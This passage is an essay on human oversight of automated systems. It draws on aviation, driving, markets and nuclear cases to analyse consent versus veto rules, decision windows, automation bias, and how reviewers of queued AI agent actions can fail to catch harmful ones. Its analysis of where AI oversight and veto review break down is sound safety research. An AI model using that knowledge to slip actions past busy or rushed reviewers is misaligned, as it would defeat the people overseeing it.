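Time pressure seems to strengthen the effect of defaults. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports four experiments on donating to charity, in which defaults clearly influenced quick decisions, some limited to 2 seconds, but had little or no influence on slower ones. The effect appeared even when participants didn't know their time was limited, so feeling rushed cannot be the whole explanation. They may not have had time to consider the alternative or switch to it.

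White and colleagues argue that two earlier studies found no effect of time because all the participants had plenty of time to decide. In one, the quick deciders took about 20 seconds, and in the other people took around 5 minutes. A default can backfire when decisions are slower. When researchers asked parents about vaccinating their sons against the human papillomavirus, 52% agreed when vaccination was the default, compared with 75% when it was not.

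Most of this research concerns consumers, patients and donors, and White and colleagues' first experiment had only 10 cents at stake. A professional protecting a company's records has more reason to resist a default. But a decision window of under 3 seconds is close to the conditions in which defaults had the strongest effect. If a veto rule led reviewers to let through a fifth of the bad items they would otherwise have stopped, their catch rate would fall from 60% to 48%, even if they answered just as often.

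### Experiments on consent and exception

Human factors researchers call a consent rule "management by consent" and a veto rule "management by exception". *Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred consent and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. A pilot with no time to approve an action may also have no time to veto it, so switching to exception when time is short can amount to handing the decision to the automation.

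People can also consent to actions they should reject. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) describes an experiment in which 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict that should have led them to reject or change what the automation proposed. Pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the action.

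*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, such as an order to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out an acceptable instruction in a way the pilot didn't expect. Pilots in the study were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, especially when the automation did more than they expected.

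Olson's *Risks of Cockpit Automation* describes an example from the Boeing 757. If a pilot enters a new landing runway, the flight computer deletes the planned altitude limits for the approach, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. When the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the aircraft to keep to those limits, but pilots frequently don't notice that the limits are gone. An operator who approves "halt and roll back" while thinking only about the halt could similarly overlook the effects of the rollback.

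Pre-staging can make people worse at checking. In a simulator study Olson describes, pilots whose system loaded controllers' instructions into the flight computer for them were less likely to notice an order to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some tried to fix what they thought was a faulty autopilot. Olson suggests that pilots who no longer enter instructions themselves know less about the aircraft's current state.

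*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that low trust in the automation was also associated with poor detection, as was high trust in air traffic control. A second reviewer may not help much. *Risks of Cockpit Automation* reports that the second crew member catches relatively few errors because both pilots understand the situation in much the same way.

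The table assumes an "always correct" reviewer and therefore makes both rules look better than they are. If reviewers approve three in ten of the bad items they examine, about two of the ten bad items run even under a consent rule, and about six under a veto rule.

Direct comparisons of the two rules have given mixed results. In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had operators supervise up to four simulated drones. According to Cummings and Mitchell's summary in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, people performed better and understood the situation better under consent than under manual control or exception. A 2004 follow-up by Ruff and other colleagues found no difference.

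Cummings and Mitchell then ran their own experiment with twelve people, each supervising four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action in a box shown for up to 30 seconds. At the other levels, the operator armed and fired them. Occasionally a message in a chat window removed a target from the list, and the operator had to make sure no drone attacked it.

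Operators destroyed eight wrong targets, seven of them in the busier sessions. Those with the veto rule destroyed more wrong targets than those at the two middle levels. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that the veto group had become complacent, and they advise against management by exception where a mistaken action would have severe consequences, such as releasing a weapon.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. The difference was not statistically significant, and people at the fully manual level also destroyed more wrong targets than those in the middle, although nothing fired automatically at the manual level. The experiment is better evidence that a long veto period doesn't guarantee a veto. Thirty seconds is longer than most of the systems considered here allow, but it helps only if the operator has read the chat message and connects it with the box on the screen.

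*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) gives somewhat better support for keeping the final step with a person. Participants tracked a target and monitored a display while a computer helped with weapons. The computer found and identified the target, then either fired or left the firing to the participant. People responded faster to the monitoring task when they controlled the firing, so making the final decision may have kept them more alert.

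A veto rule did well when the proposed action was always right. In *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, Kenny and Fern had six pilots fly a simulated drone near Los Angeles airport and respond to instructions from TCAS, the airliners' collision avoidance system. Under the veto rule, the software drafted the manoeuvre and flew it after 5 seconds unless the pilot rejected it. Compliance was 90%, compared with 74% when pilots edited the route by hand and 64% when they used a quicker altitude control. Pilots responded to 96% of the instructions under the veto rule, so the timer ran out on only about one in 25.

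Every drafted manoeuvre matched the TCAS instruction, so the study can't show how often pilots would have stopped a bad one. The release rule matters most when people often fail to answer, but these pilots and Westin's air traffic controllers rarely failed to.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to F-16 fighters in 2014. The software continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. It also calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now. When that recovery path is about to touch the safety margin above the ground, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

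Markers on the pilot's display move together as the recovery approaches, and once it starts, the pilot can cancel it with a switch on the control stick. The recovery doesn't wait for the pilot's approval, because pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns. In 2016 the system recovered the F-16 of a student pilot who had passed out during a training flight over Arizona. By the early 2020s it had saved more than ten pilots.

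Because a missed recovery would be so serious, the formula suggests acting on even a small chance of a crash. The designers instead ranked avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. They could do this because the software reacts almost instantly, so it can leave the pilot in control until a crash is nearly certain. A slower system would have had to pull up earlier, which would have interrupted a lot of normal flying because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose.

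This case is unusually favourable, however, because the ground doesn't move, the map is reliable, and almost every pilot would want the same manoeuvre. An unnecessary recovery is also usually only a nuisance.

### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

TCAS cannot move most airliners itself, so if the crew does not respond, the aircraft does not carry out the instruction, just as under a consent rule. US rules allow pilots to ignore an instruction only if they can see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. Kenny and Fern cite estimates that pilots comply with only about 50 to 60% of instructions.

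TCAS gives the two aircraft opposite instructions, which makes partial compliance risky. If each crew followed 60% of its instructions, independently of the other, both would comply in only 36% of encounters. Often one crew's response is enough, but sometimes a crew that follows TCAS moves into the path of one that doesn't.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying passengers and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instructions. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing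 all 71 people on board.

The Tupolev's crew did answer in time, but they had to choose between two authorities. German investigators found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS.

International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, when a controller's instruction conflicts with it. Airbus has also developed an autopilot mode that flies the TCAS manoeuvre unless the pilots intervene, so the aircraft now responds even if they do nothing. The case for this default is strong in this type of emergency, because the TCAS units on the two aircraft coordinate their manoeuvres and a controller on the ground cannot react as quickly.

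### MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. A high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, can lead to a stall. If the angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. It did this without the pilots' approval, so it worked under automatic release.

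The original version of MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down during a normal climb. The pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on their control columns, but it could start again 5 seconds after they released them. They countered it more than 20 times before losing control, and 189 people died. In March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and another 157 people died.

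Two switches in the cockpit could have stopped MCAS for the rest of the flight. A different crew had used them on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash, and landed safely. Boeing expected pilots to treat an MCAS fault like any other runaway of the tail trim and respond within seconds. But it had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, and the false sensor reading also set off several other warnings. The Ethiopian Airlines crew used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS activated again.

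Pilots can therefore have an override and still lack control. Olson describes an earlier case, an Airbus A300 that crashed at Nagoya in 1994. The autopilot was in a mode for abandoning a landing and was trimming the nose up while the pilots were trying to lower it. That mode blocked their attempts to trim the nose down, and they didn't understand why.

MCAS and the F-16 system both moved the aircraft without waiting for approval, so the release rule can't explain why the F-16 system saved lives while MCAS caused deaths. The F-16 system performs one manoeuvre and returns control, while MCAS could repeat its action indefinitely because of a single faulty sensor. F-16 pilots also knew about their system and had trained to use it. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event, and can't push the nose down further than the pilots can counter by pulling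 back on the column.

### Whether setting the rule counts as deciding

Defenders of fast systems can argue that a human did decide, by approving the threshold and the release rule. This argument from prior authorisation is fairly strong, because people who set a rule in advance can study data, run tests and consult others, while a reviewer may have 3 seconds. An advance decision can also express what a person wants better than a choice in the moment could. Nearly all pilots, if asked beforehand, would approve of an automatic recovery for times when they are unconscious and can't choose.

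This argument works only if the approval covers the action the system takes. The approval's scope must be clear and match what the software measures. Boeing's engineers intended MCAS to act when the angle of attack was high, but it acted when a sensor reported a high angle, even if a fault had made the reading false. Nobody had intended to authorise nose-down commands during a normal climb. Similarly, a manager might approve "halting agents that threaten live data" when the software halts any agent that issues a certain kind of command.

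The people setting the rule also need to foresee the situations it will cover. Olson points out that designers can't anticipate every good reason a pilot might have to override the automation. Foresight is easier for a narrow class of situations with one obvious response, such as pulling up before hitting a mountain. It is much harder when the right response depends on context, as with a rollback, or on who is near a target. The more a decision to act depends on facts that emerge later, the less an earlier approval can settle it.

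Someone on duty must know the settings, or nobody will notice when they no longer fit the situation. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes simulations in which operators assigned tasks to several drones and then planned their routes. Operators did better when both tasks had a similar level of automation. When the levels differed, operators sometimes acted on a false belief about which setting was in force. This is a practical argument against giving every type of queued item its own threshold and release rule, even though applying the cost formula would do so. A company might do better with two or three clearly labelled settings than with dozens of optimal ones.

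Finally, somebody must revise the authorisation when conditions change. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key safety documents did not fully reflect the change. After the first crash, the US aviation regulator estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate. There was also a warning before Überlingen. In January 2001, 17 months earlier, two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS.

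Early intervention makes thresholds harder to revise. As Dekker and Woods observe, it ends the situation whether or not a problem was developing, so nobody learns if it was necessary. After a close call, people move towards intervening early, but without evidence that this is needed they may drift back. Similarly, when an agent is halted because a system predicts it will delete data, nobody can tell from the log whether the deletion would have happened. A company could run a sample of halted actions on a copy of its data to find out what they would have done.

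Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, suggests letting users not only reject a single decision but also change a threshold, temporarily or for certain types of future case, and test the change on past cases. In one example, software warns that a pump is about to fail. The plant's operator can ignore the warning if a spare pump is ready, or raise the threshold after checking whether it would still have caught earlier failures. Permanent changes to the system are a separate step. Being able to adjust thresholds gives the person on duty some part in the prior authorisation, but only where there is time to experiment and the consequences of a wrong guess are tolerable.

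When these conditions hold, we can say that a human decided, but it may not have been the reviewer. For the F-16, the gap between decider and reviewer is small, because the pilots know the rule and are the people it protects. For MCAS, engineers and managers made the decision, but the pilots were legally responsible for the flight. Olson calls this mismatch the responsibility-authority double bind. If a company defends its system by pointing to prior authorisation, responsibility for a foreseeable failure should fall mainly on whoever approved the settings, even if the operator on duty had a veto button.

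## Whether a person has time to refuse

To veto a queued item, a person has to notice it, understand what it would do, choose to stop it and act. All four steps must fit inside the decision window:

decision window = lead time − technical delays

In the 200-agent example, the lead time is 3 seconds. Suppose the forecast and the screen update take 0.2 seconds, and the halt takes another 0.3 seconds to work. The operator then has 2.5 seconds. Someone who changes their mind has slightly less, because people can't cancel a movement they are just about to make.

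Response times are lopsided: nobody answers instantly, but a few answers take very long. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. If *W* is the decision window, *m* the median response time and σ the spread of the logarithm, the share of intended vetoes that arrive in time is

Φ(ln(W / m) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With a median of 2 seconds and a spread of 0.5, about 67% of intended vetoes arrive in time. The average response takes about 2.3 seconds, so a designer who looked only at the average would think 2.5 seconds was enough, yet a third of the vetoes come too late.

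Two seconds may be enough to reject an item at a glance, but checking whether an agent is deleting live records or test data takes longer. If understanding the case raises the median response time to 5 seconds, only about 8% of vetoes arrive in time. That median is realistic, since the air traffic controllers in Westin's experiment took 5 to 6 seconds on average to respond to advice about a familiar kind of problem.

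| Decision window | In time, median 2 seconds | In time, median 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 67% | 8% |
| 5 seconds | 97% | 50% |
| 10 seconds | over 99% | 92% |
| 15 seconds | over 99% | 99% |

Faster software wouldn't help much. Cutting the technical delays from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds would raise the 8% to about 14%. A short window also affects which vetoes get through, because operators who stop to check are the most likely to miss the deadline.

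### When the reviewer is busy

These figures assume the operator is free when the item appears. Suppose each item takes the operator 45 seconds, including finding out afterwards what the agent was doing and restarting it if the halt was a mistake. Sixty items an hour then fill 75% of the operator's time, and 80 fill all of it. At 100 an hour, the operator falls 20 items further behind every hour and ends an eight-hour shift with 160 waiting.

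Even at 60 an hour there is a problem. If items arrive at random, the operator is already busy when three out of four of them appear. For items that each take the same time *S*, with the operator busy for a fraction ρ of the hour, the average wait before the operator can start on a new item is

ρ × S / (2 × (1 − ρ))

which comes to 67.5 seconds here. An item with a 2.5-second window has expired long before then. Under a veto rule, it still needs the operator's attention, because someone has to check the agent that the software halted. If the operator finishes each item before turning to the next, the share of intended vetoes that arrive in time falls from 67% to about 17%. An operator who drops everything for each new item will do better, but will then have to work out where they were with the last one.

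Daily totals can hide a shortage of time. The 100 flagged actions a day in the earlier example take 75 minutes altogether, which one person can easily manage over a day, but not if a faulty update makes all 100 arrive within the same hour.

### How long drivers need

Carmakers face a similar problem when an automated car reaches a situation it can't handle and signals the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

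The longest average takeover time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers generally took over later when they had more time, by 1.35 seconds on average, probably because they used it to check their mirrors and settle into position. A slow takeover is therefore not necessarily worse than a quick one, which may be a panicked swerve.

Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to drivers' response time. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, though few studies compared them. They were about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, so studies that repeat the test may make people look quicker than they would be in a rare emergency. If holding a phone added the same 1.33 seconds to the operator's 2-second median response time, the share of vetoes arriving in time would fall from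 67% to 28%.

Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes depend on the slowest responses rather than the average. Their averages also leave out drivers who never reacted, and nearly all the studies used simulators. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports simulations in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. The researchers advise designers to plan for the whole range.

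The results also depend on what counts as taking over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, separates physical readiness from conscious control. A driver is physically ready once their hands are back on the wheel. This takes about the same time in different situations, perhaps because it is partly a reflex. Conscious control starts with the first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way.

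Drivers take much longer to drive well again than to touch the wheel. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane after the automation switched off. A log that recorded only when the driver touched the wheel would leave out almost all of this recovery. Similarly, a click on a veto button is evidence that the reviewer responded, but only weak evidence that they understood the item.

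Drivers therefore need spare time after they take over. In the studies that the review compares, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended warning times left them an average of 6 more seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested this with 57 people in a simulator, who were travelling at 100 km/h and had 7 seconds to avoid a crash scene ahead. Drivers did best and felt most comfortable when they had about 5 to 6 seconds left after taking over. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds. With much longer warnings, drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

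These times don't apply directly to a reviewer. Pressing a button takes less time than steering around something, but a proposed rollback of several hours' work is much harder to understand than a crash scene on the road.

### Losing track while watching

Someone who has been watching automation may lose track of what it is doing and have to use part of the decision window to catch up. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people worked on a simulated control task with different amounts of automation, which sometimes failed. While the automation worked, people benefited most when it carried out the actions for them. When it failed, they found it harder to recover because they hadn't been carrying out the actions themselves. A veto rule creates the same conditions, because the software acts and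 the person takes part only when something looks wrong.

To keep drivers attentive, Merat and colleagues tested using an eye tracker to switch off the automation whenever the driver looked away from the road for 10 seconds. In a comparison drive, the automation switched off every six minutes regardless of where the driver looked. With the eye tracker, about half the drivers learned by the third switch-off to watch the road well enough to keep the automation running. But drivers' gaze was more erratic and their steering less stable after switch-offs caused by looking away than after the predictable ones. Such a system returns control to people when they are least ready for it. Tracking a reviewer's attention could help decide whether to rely on their veto, but an inattentive reviewer still needs time to catch up.

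### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and video. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

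| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision but holds back the brakes for a second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
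| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

Most of the available time had passed before the software predicted a collision. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't programmed it to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although its operators had occasionally seen people do this.

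Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and needlessly. During that second, the software could check the hazard again or the operator could take over, but the operator got no signal that the second had begun. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if the braking it was allowed to use could still prevent the crash. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. Because the delay used up one of the 1.2 seconds of lead time, the operator had 0.2 seconds left after the alarm.

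An operator watching the road would not have needed the alarm. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. The lower figure assumes that the driver noticed her only as the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. Stopping from 44 mph would have taken about 2.1 seconds, leaving about 1.8 seconds to react. That was probably enough for someone already watching the road, but it is less than the average takeover time in Zhang's review.

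The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The board also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly and doing too little to keep its operators attentive. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and people become worse at monitoring automation when it rarely fails. Supervisors rarely looked at the video from inside the cars, and about five months before the crash Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

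The car also had a Volvo emergency braking system, which Uber switched off during automated driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before, avoiding the collision in 17 versions and cutting the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but an independent track test also found that the system either avoided the collision or greatly reduced the speed.

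After the crash, Uber phased out the delay, kept Volvo's system on and put a second operator back in each car. It also changed the software to retain an object's path after reclassifying it. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The sensors had detected Herzberg early enough that better software could have prevented the crash, even with a distracted operator.

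### Ways to make more time

Predicting earlier gives a reviewer more time to refuse. If the median response takes 5 seconds, the reviewer needs a window of about 11.4 seconds for 95% of vetoes to arrive on time, so the system must predict nearly 12 seconds ahead. That is four times the lead time in the example, and the agent may not have settled on its next action that early.

Earlier forecasts also tend to produce more false alarms. Suppose 20 of the 60 items an hour are real dangers and 40 are false alarms. If forecasting earlier doubles the false alarms, the reviewer gets 100 items an hour. They have more time to refuse each one, but there are too many to review them all.

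Designers can instead slow the process down, as Saunders and colleagues did with their Atari games. Software agents can often wait. If the system held every one of the 10,000 daily actions for 12 seconds, each of the 200 agents would lose 10 minutes a day. Holding only the 100 flagged actions would add 20 minutes of waiting a day in total across all agents. Either way, a free operator whose median response time is 5 seconds would get about 98% of vetoes in on time, up from 8%. For many office tasks, a 3-second deadline is therefore the company's choice. For an agent responding to a cyberattack, or a car approaching a pedestrian, waiting may be more dangerous.

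A fixed delay still isn't enough when the operator is busy and new items wait more than a minute on average. A safe holding state removes the deadline because the software suspends the agent, with its files untouched, until someone has looked at the case. But work stops in the meantime, and some machines have no such state. For example, a car can slow down when its driver fails to take over, but it becomes a hazard if it stops in a motorway lane.

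### Trading halts and the nuclear time rule

Stock exchanges use a holding state for whole markets. In the United States, for most of the trading day, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7% or 13%. If it falls by 20%, trading stops until the next day. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, emphasise that exchanges set the level in advance, "when everyone was calm", so nobody has to decide during a panic. The halt works under automatic release, which people approved beforehand, but it gives everyone time to think about what to do next.

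Trading halts also have drawbacks. Investors who need to sell can't, and the prospect of a halt may make others sell sooner. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016, with limits of 5% and 7%. Trading stopped early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule, saying it had drawn prices towards the limits.

The nuclear industry tries to avoid relying on quick human responses. British designers generally assume that operators will do nothing for the first 30 minutes of an accident, so automatic systems have to keep the plant safe during that time. *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, also covers designs that depart from this assumption.

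In 1978, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took up the question of whether operators had enough time to act, when existing plants relied on them to respond to certain events. Its *Item B-17* gives the example of reactors whose operators had to switch the emergency cooling system over by hand after a pipe broke. The size of the break determined how long they had. The American Nuclear Society's later standard for such actions, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), sets time tests that an operator's action must pass before a safety analysis can count on it. If the action fails these tests, the plant needs automatic protection or a redesign. The current version, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants should validate these times and keep track of them.

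Regulators can ask for evidence that people have enough time to act. One nuclear plant changed its emergency procedure, cutting the time operators had to switch over the cooling system after a small pipe break to 11.3 minutes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed the change in 1997 and found that the company didn't have adequate evidence to support it. Switching over a cooling system is a much bigger job than pressing a veto button, but few companies that give reviewers only a few seconds to veto a decision could produce test results showing that this is enough time.

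Under the 30-minute assumption, operators may act sooner, but the design can't depend on it. This makes the design expensive, because the automatic protection has to work without them. The same principle, applied to the 200 agents, would require the company to show that the system is acceptable even if no veto arrives in time. An automatic halt could pass that test, but an automatic rollback probably couldn't, so the rollback would have to wait for the operator's approval, with no countdown.

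## How people review decisions a machine has prepared

A reviewer with plenty of time may still approve a bad item or reject a good one. Review makes a system safer only if the reviewer catches the software's mistakes, and the catch rate measures how often this happens. The catch rate is hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody has a list of which items were wrong. Psychologists get around this by building an aid that gives wrong advice on purpose and counting how many people follow it.

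### Errors of omission and commission

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known of these experiments in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and what to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes and said that the gauges and the map were always right.

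The aid was correct on 88 of 100 events. On six others, it gave no warning when something had happened. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Failing to act because a machine has given no warning is an error of omission. On the remaining six, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Following such an instruction is an error of commission, and students made 3.92 of these errors on average. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed every one.

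An operator reviewing pre-staged overrides makes an error of omission by missing a harmful action that the model failed to queue, and an error of commission by approving a bad override. The students caught only about 35% of the wrong instructions, even though the evidence against each one was on the same screen.

Students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about modern cockpits. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it got right and about 6 fewer on the others. Part of that loss was unavoidable, since students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow. If the mistakes the aid caused had been twice as serious as the ones it prevented, the students would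 have been better off without it.

On average, students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in it doesn't explain their errors. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought it often gave bad instructions made fewer, though they may have thought so because they had checked its instructions and found mistakes. Telling reviewers that a system is fallible is evidently not enough to make them check it.

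### Wrong recommendations

The US Navy wanted operators to be able to redirect its new Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should recommend which missile to send when a new target appeared. After about 90 minutes of training, 64 engineering students chose missiles from a printed table, once with recommendations and once without. Half of them also had intelligence that made the software's recommendation wrong and that the software could not take into account.

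The students decided faster with recommendations, but not more accurately. When the recommendation was wrong, significantly more of them chose the wrong missile. They took no longer to decide in these cases, so many may not have noticed any conflict. Each student made only one decision with recommendations, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Cummings and Guerlain nevertheless removed the recommendations from the next prototype, which would list the missiles that could reach the target and leave the choice to the operator.

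In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had eighteen people make targeting decisions with software that either organised the information or also recommended what to do. When the software was fairly reliable, its occasional errors reduced people's accuracy more if it made recommendations. When it was less reliable, its errors reduced accuracy with both designs.

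Experienced professionals also perform worse when an automated aid makes mistakes. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, found that air traffic controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid, but did significantly worse when the aid was imperfect. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions from software made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience.

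### When people commit to an answer first

In several later experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw any advice, so the researchers could tell when the advice changed a decision. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants then usually saw a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. They could keep or change their answer.

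People changed their answers in 23% of the trials with a recommendation. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. However, their measure counts changes towards both right and wrong answers, so it shows how much people relied on the advice but not whether they relied on it too much. Participants had also identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, so many had little reason to keep their first answer.

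In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original study. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had undergone extensive testing as for one still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

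The researchers think military education and training with AI may explain the difference. That is plausible, but the cadets also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, and took the test three years later. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, though this doesn't rule out every other explanation.

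Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as distrust of algorithms. Judging from the number of trials, this figure seems to include cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to change. If so, the figure greatly overstates their distrust.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found a much stronger effect of advice in simulated drone strikes. In the first of two experiments, 135 people watched a rapid series of aerial images, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it had shown. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers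 had reminded everyone beforehand that mistakes could kill children.

When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Those who reversed their answers were no more confident afterwards, so they seem to have deferred to the robot without being convinced.

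Deferring to the robot would have been reasonable if it had been at least as accurate as the participants. Someone who is right 72% of the time and disagrees with an equally accurate adviser has an even chance of being right. If the adviser is only guessing, they should keep their own answer, which will still be right 72% of the time. Participants received no feedback about accuracy, so they couldn't tell which situation they were in. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their decisions more often. A company that doesn't tell its reviewers how often the model is wrong puts them in the same position.

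### Anthropic's test of human approvals

Reviewers of AI agents face a different task because they approve a long series of mostly harmless commands. The August 2026 study behind Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default compared people with the auto mode classifier at this task. Anthropic ran the study on its own product.

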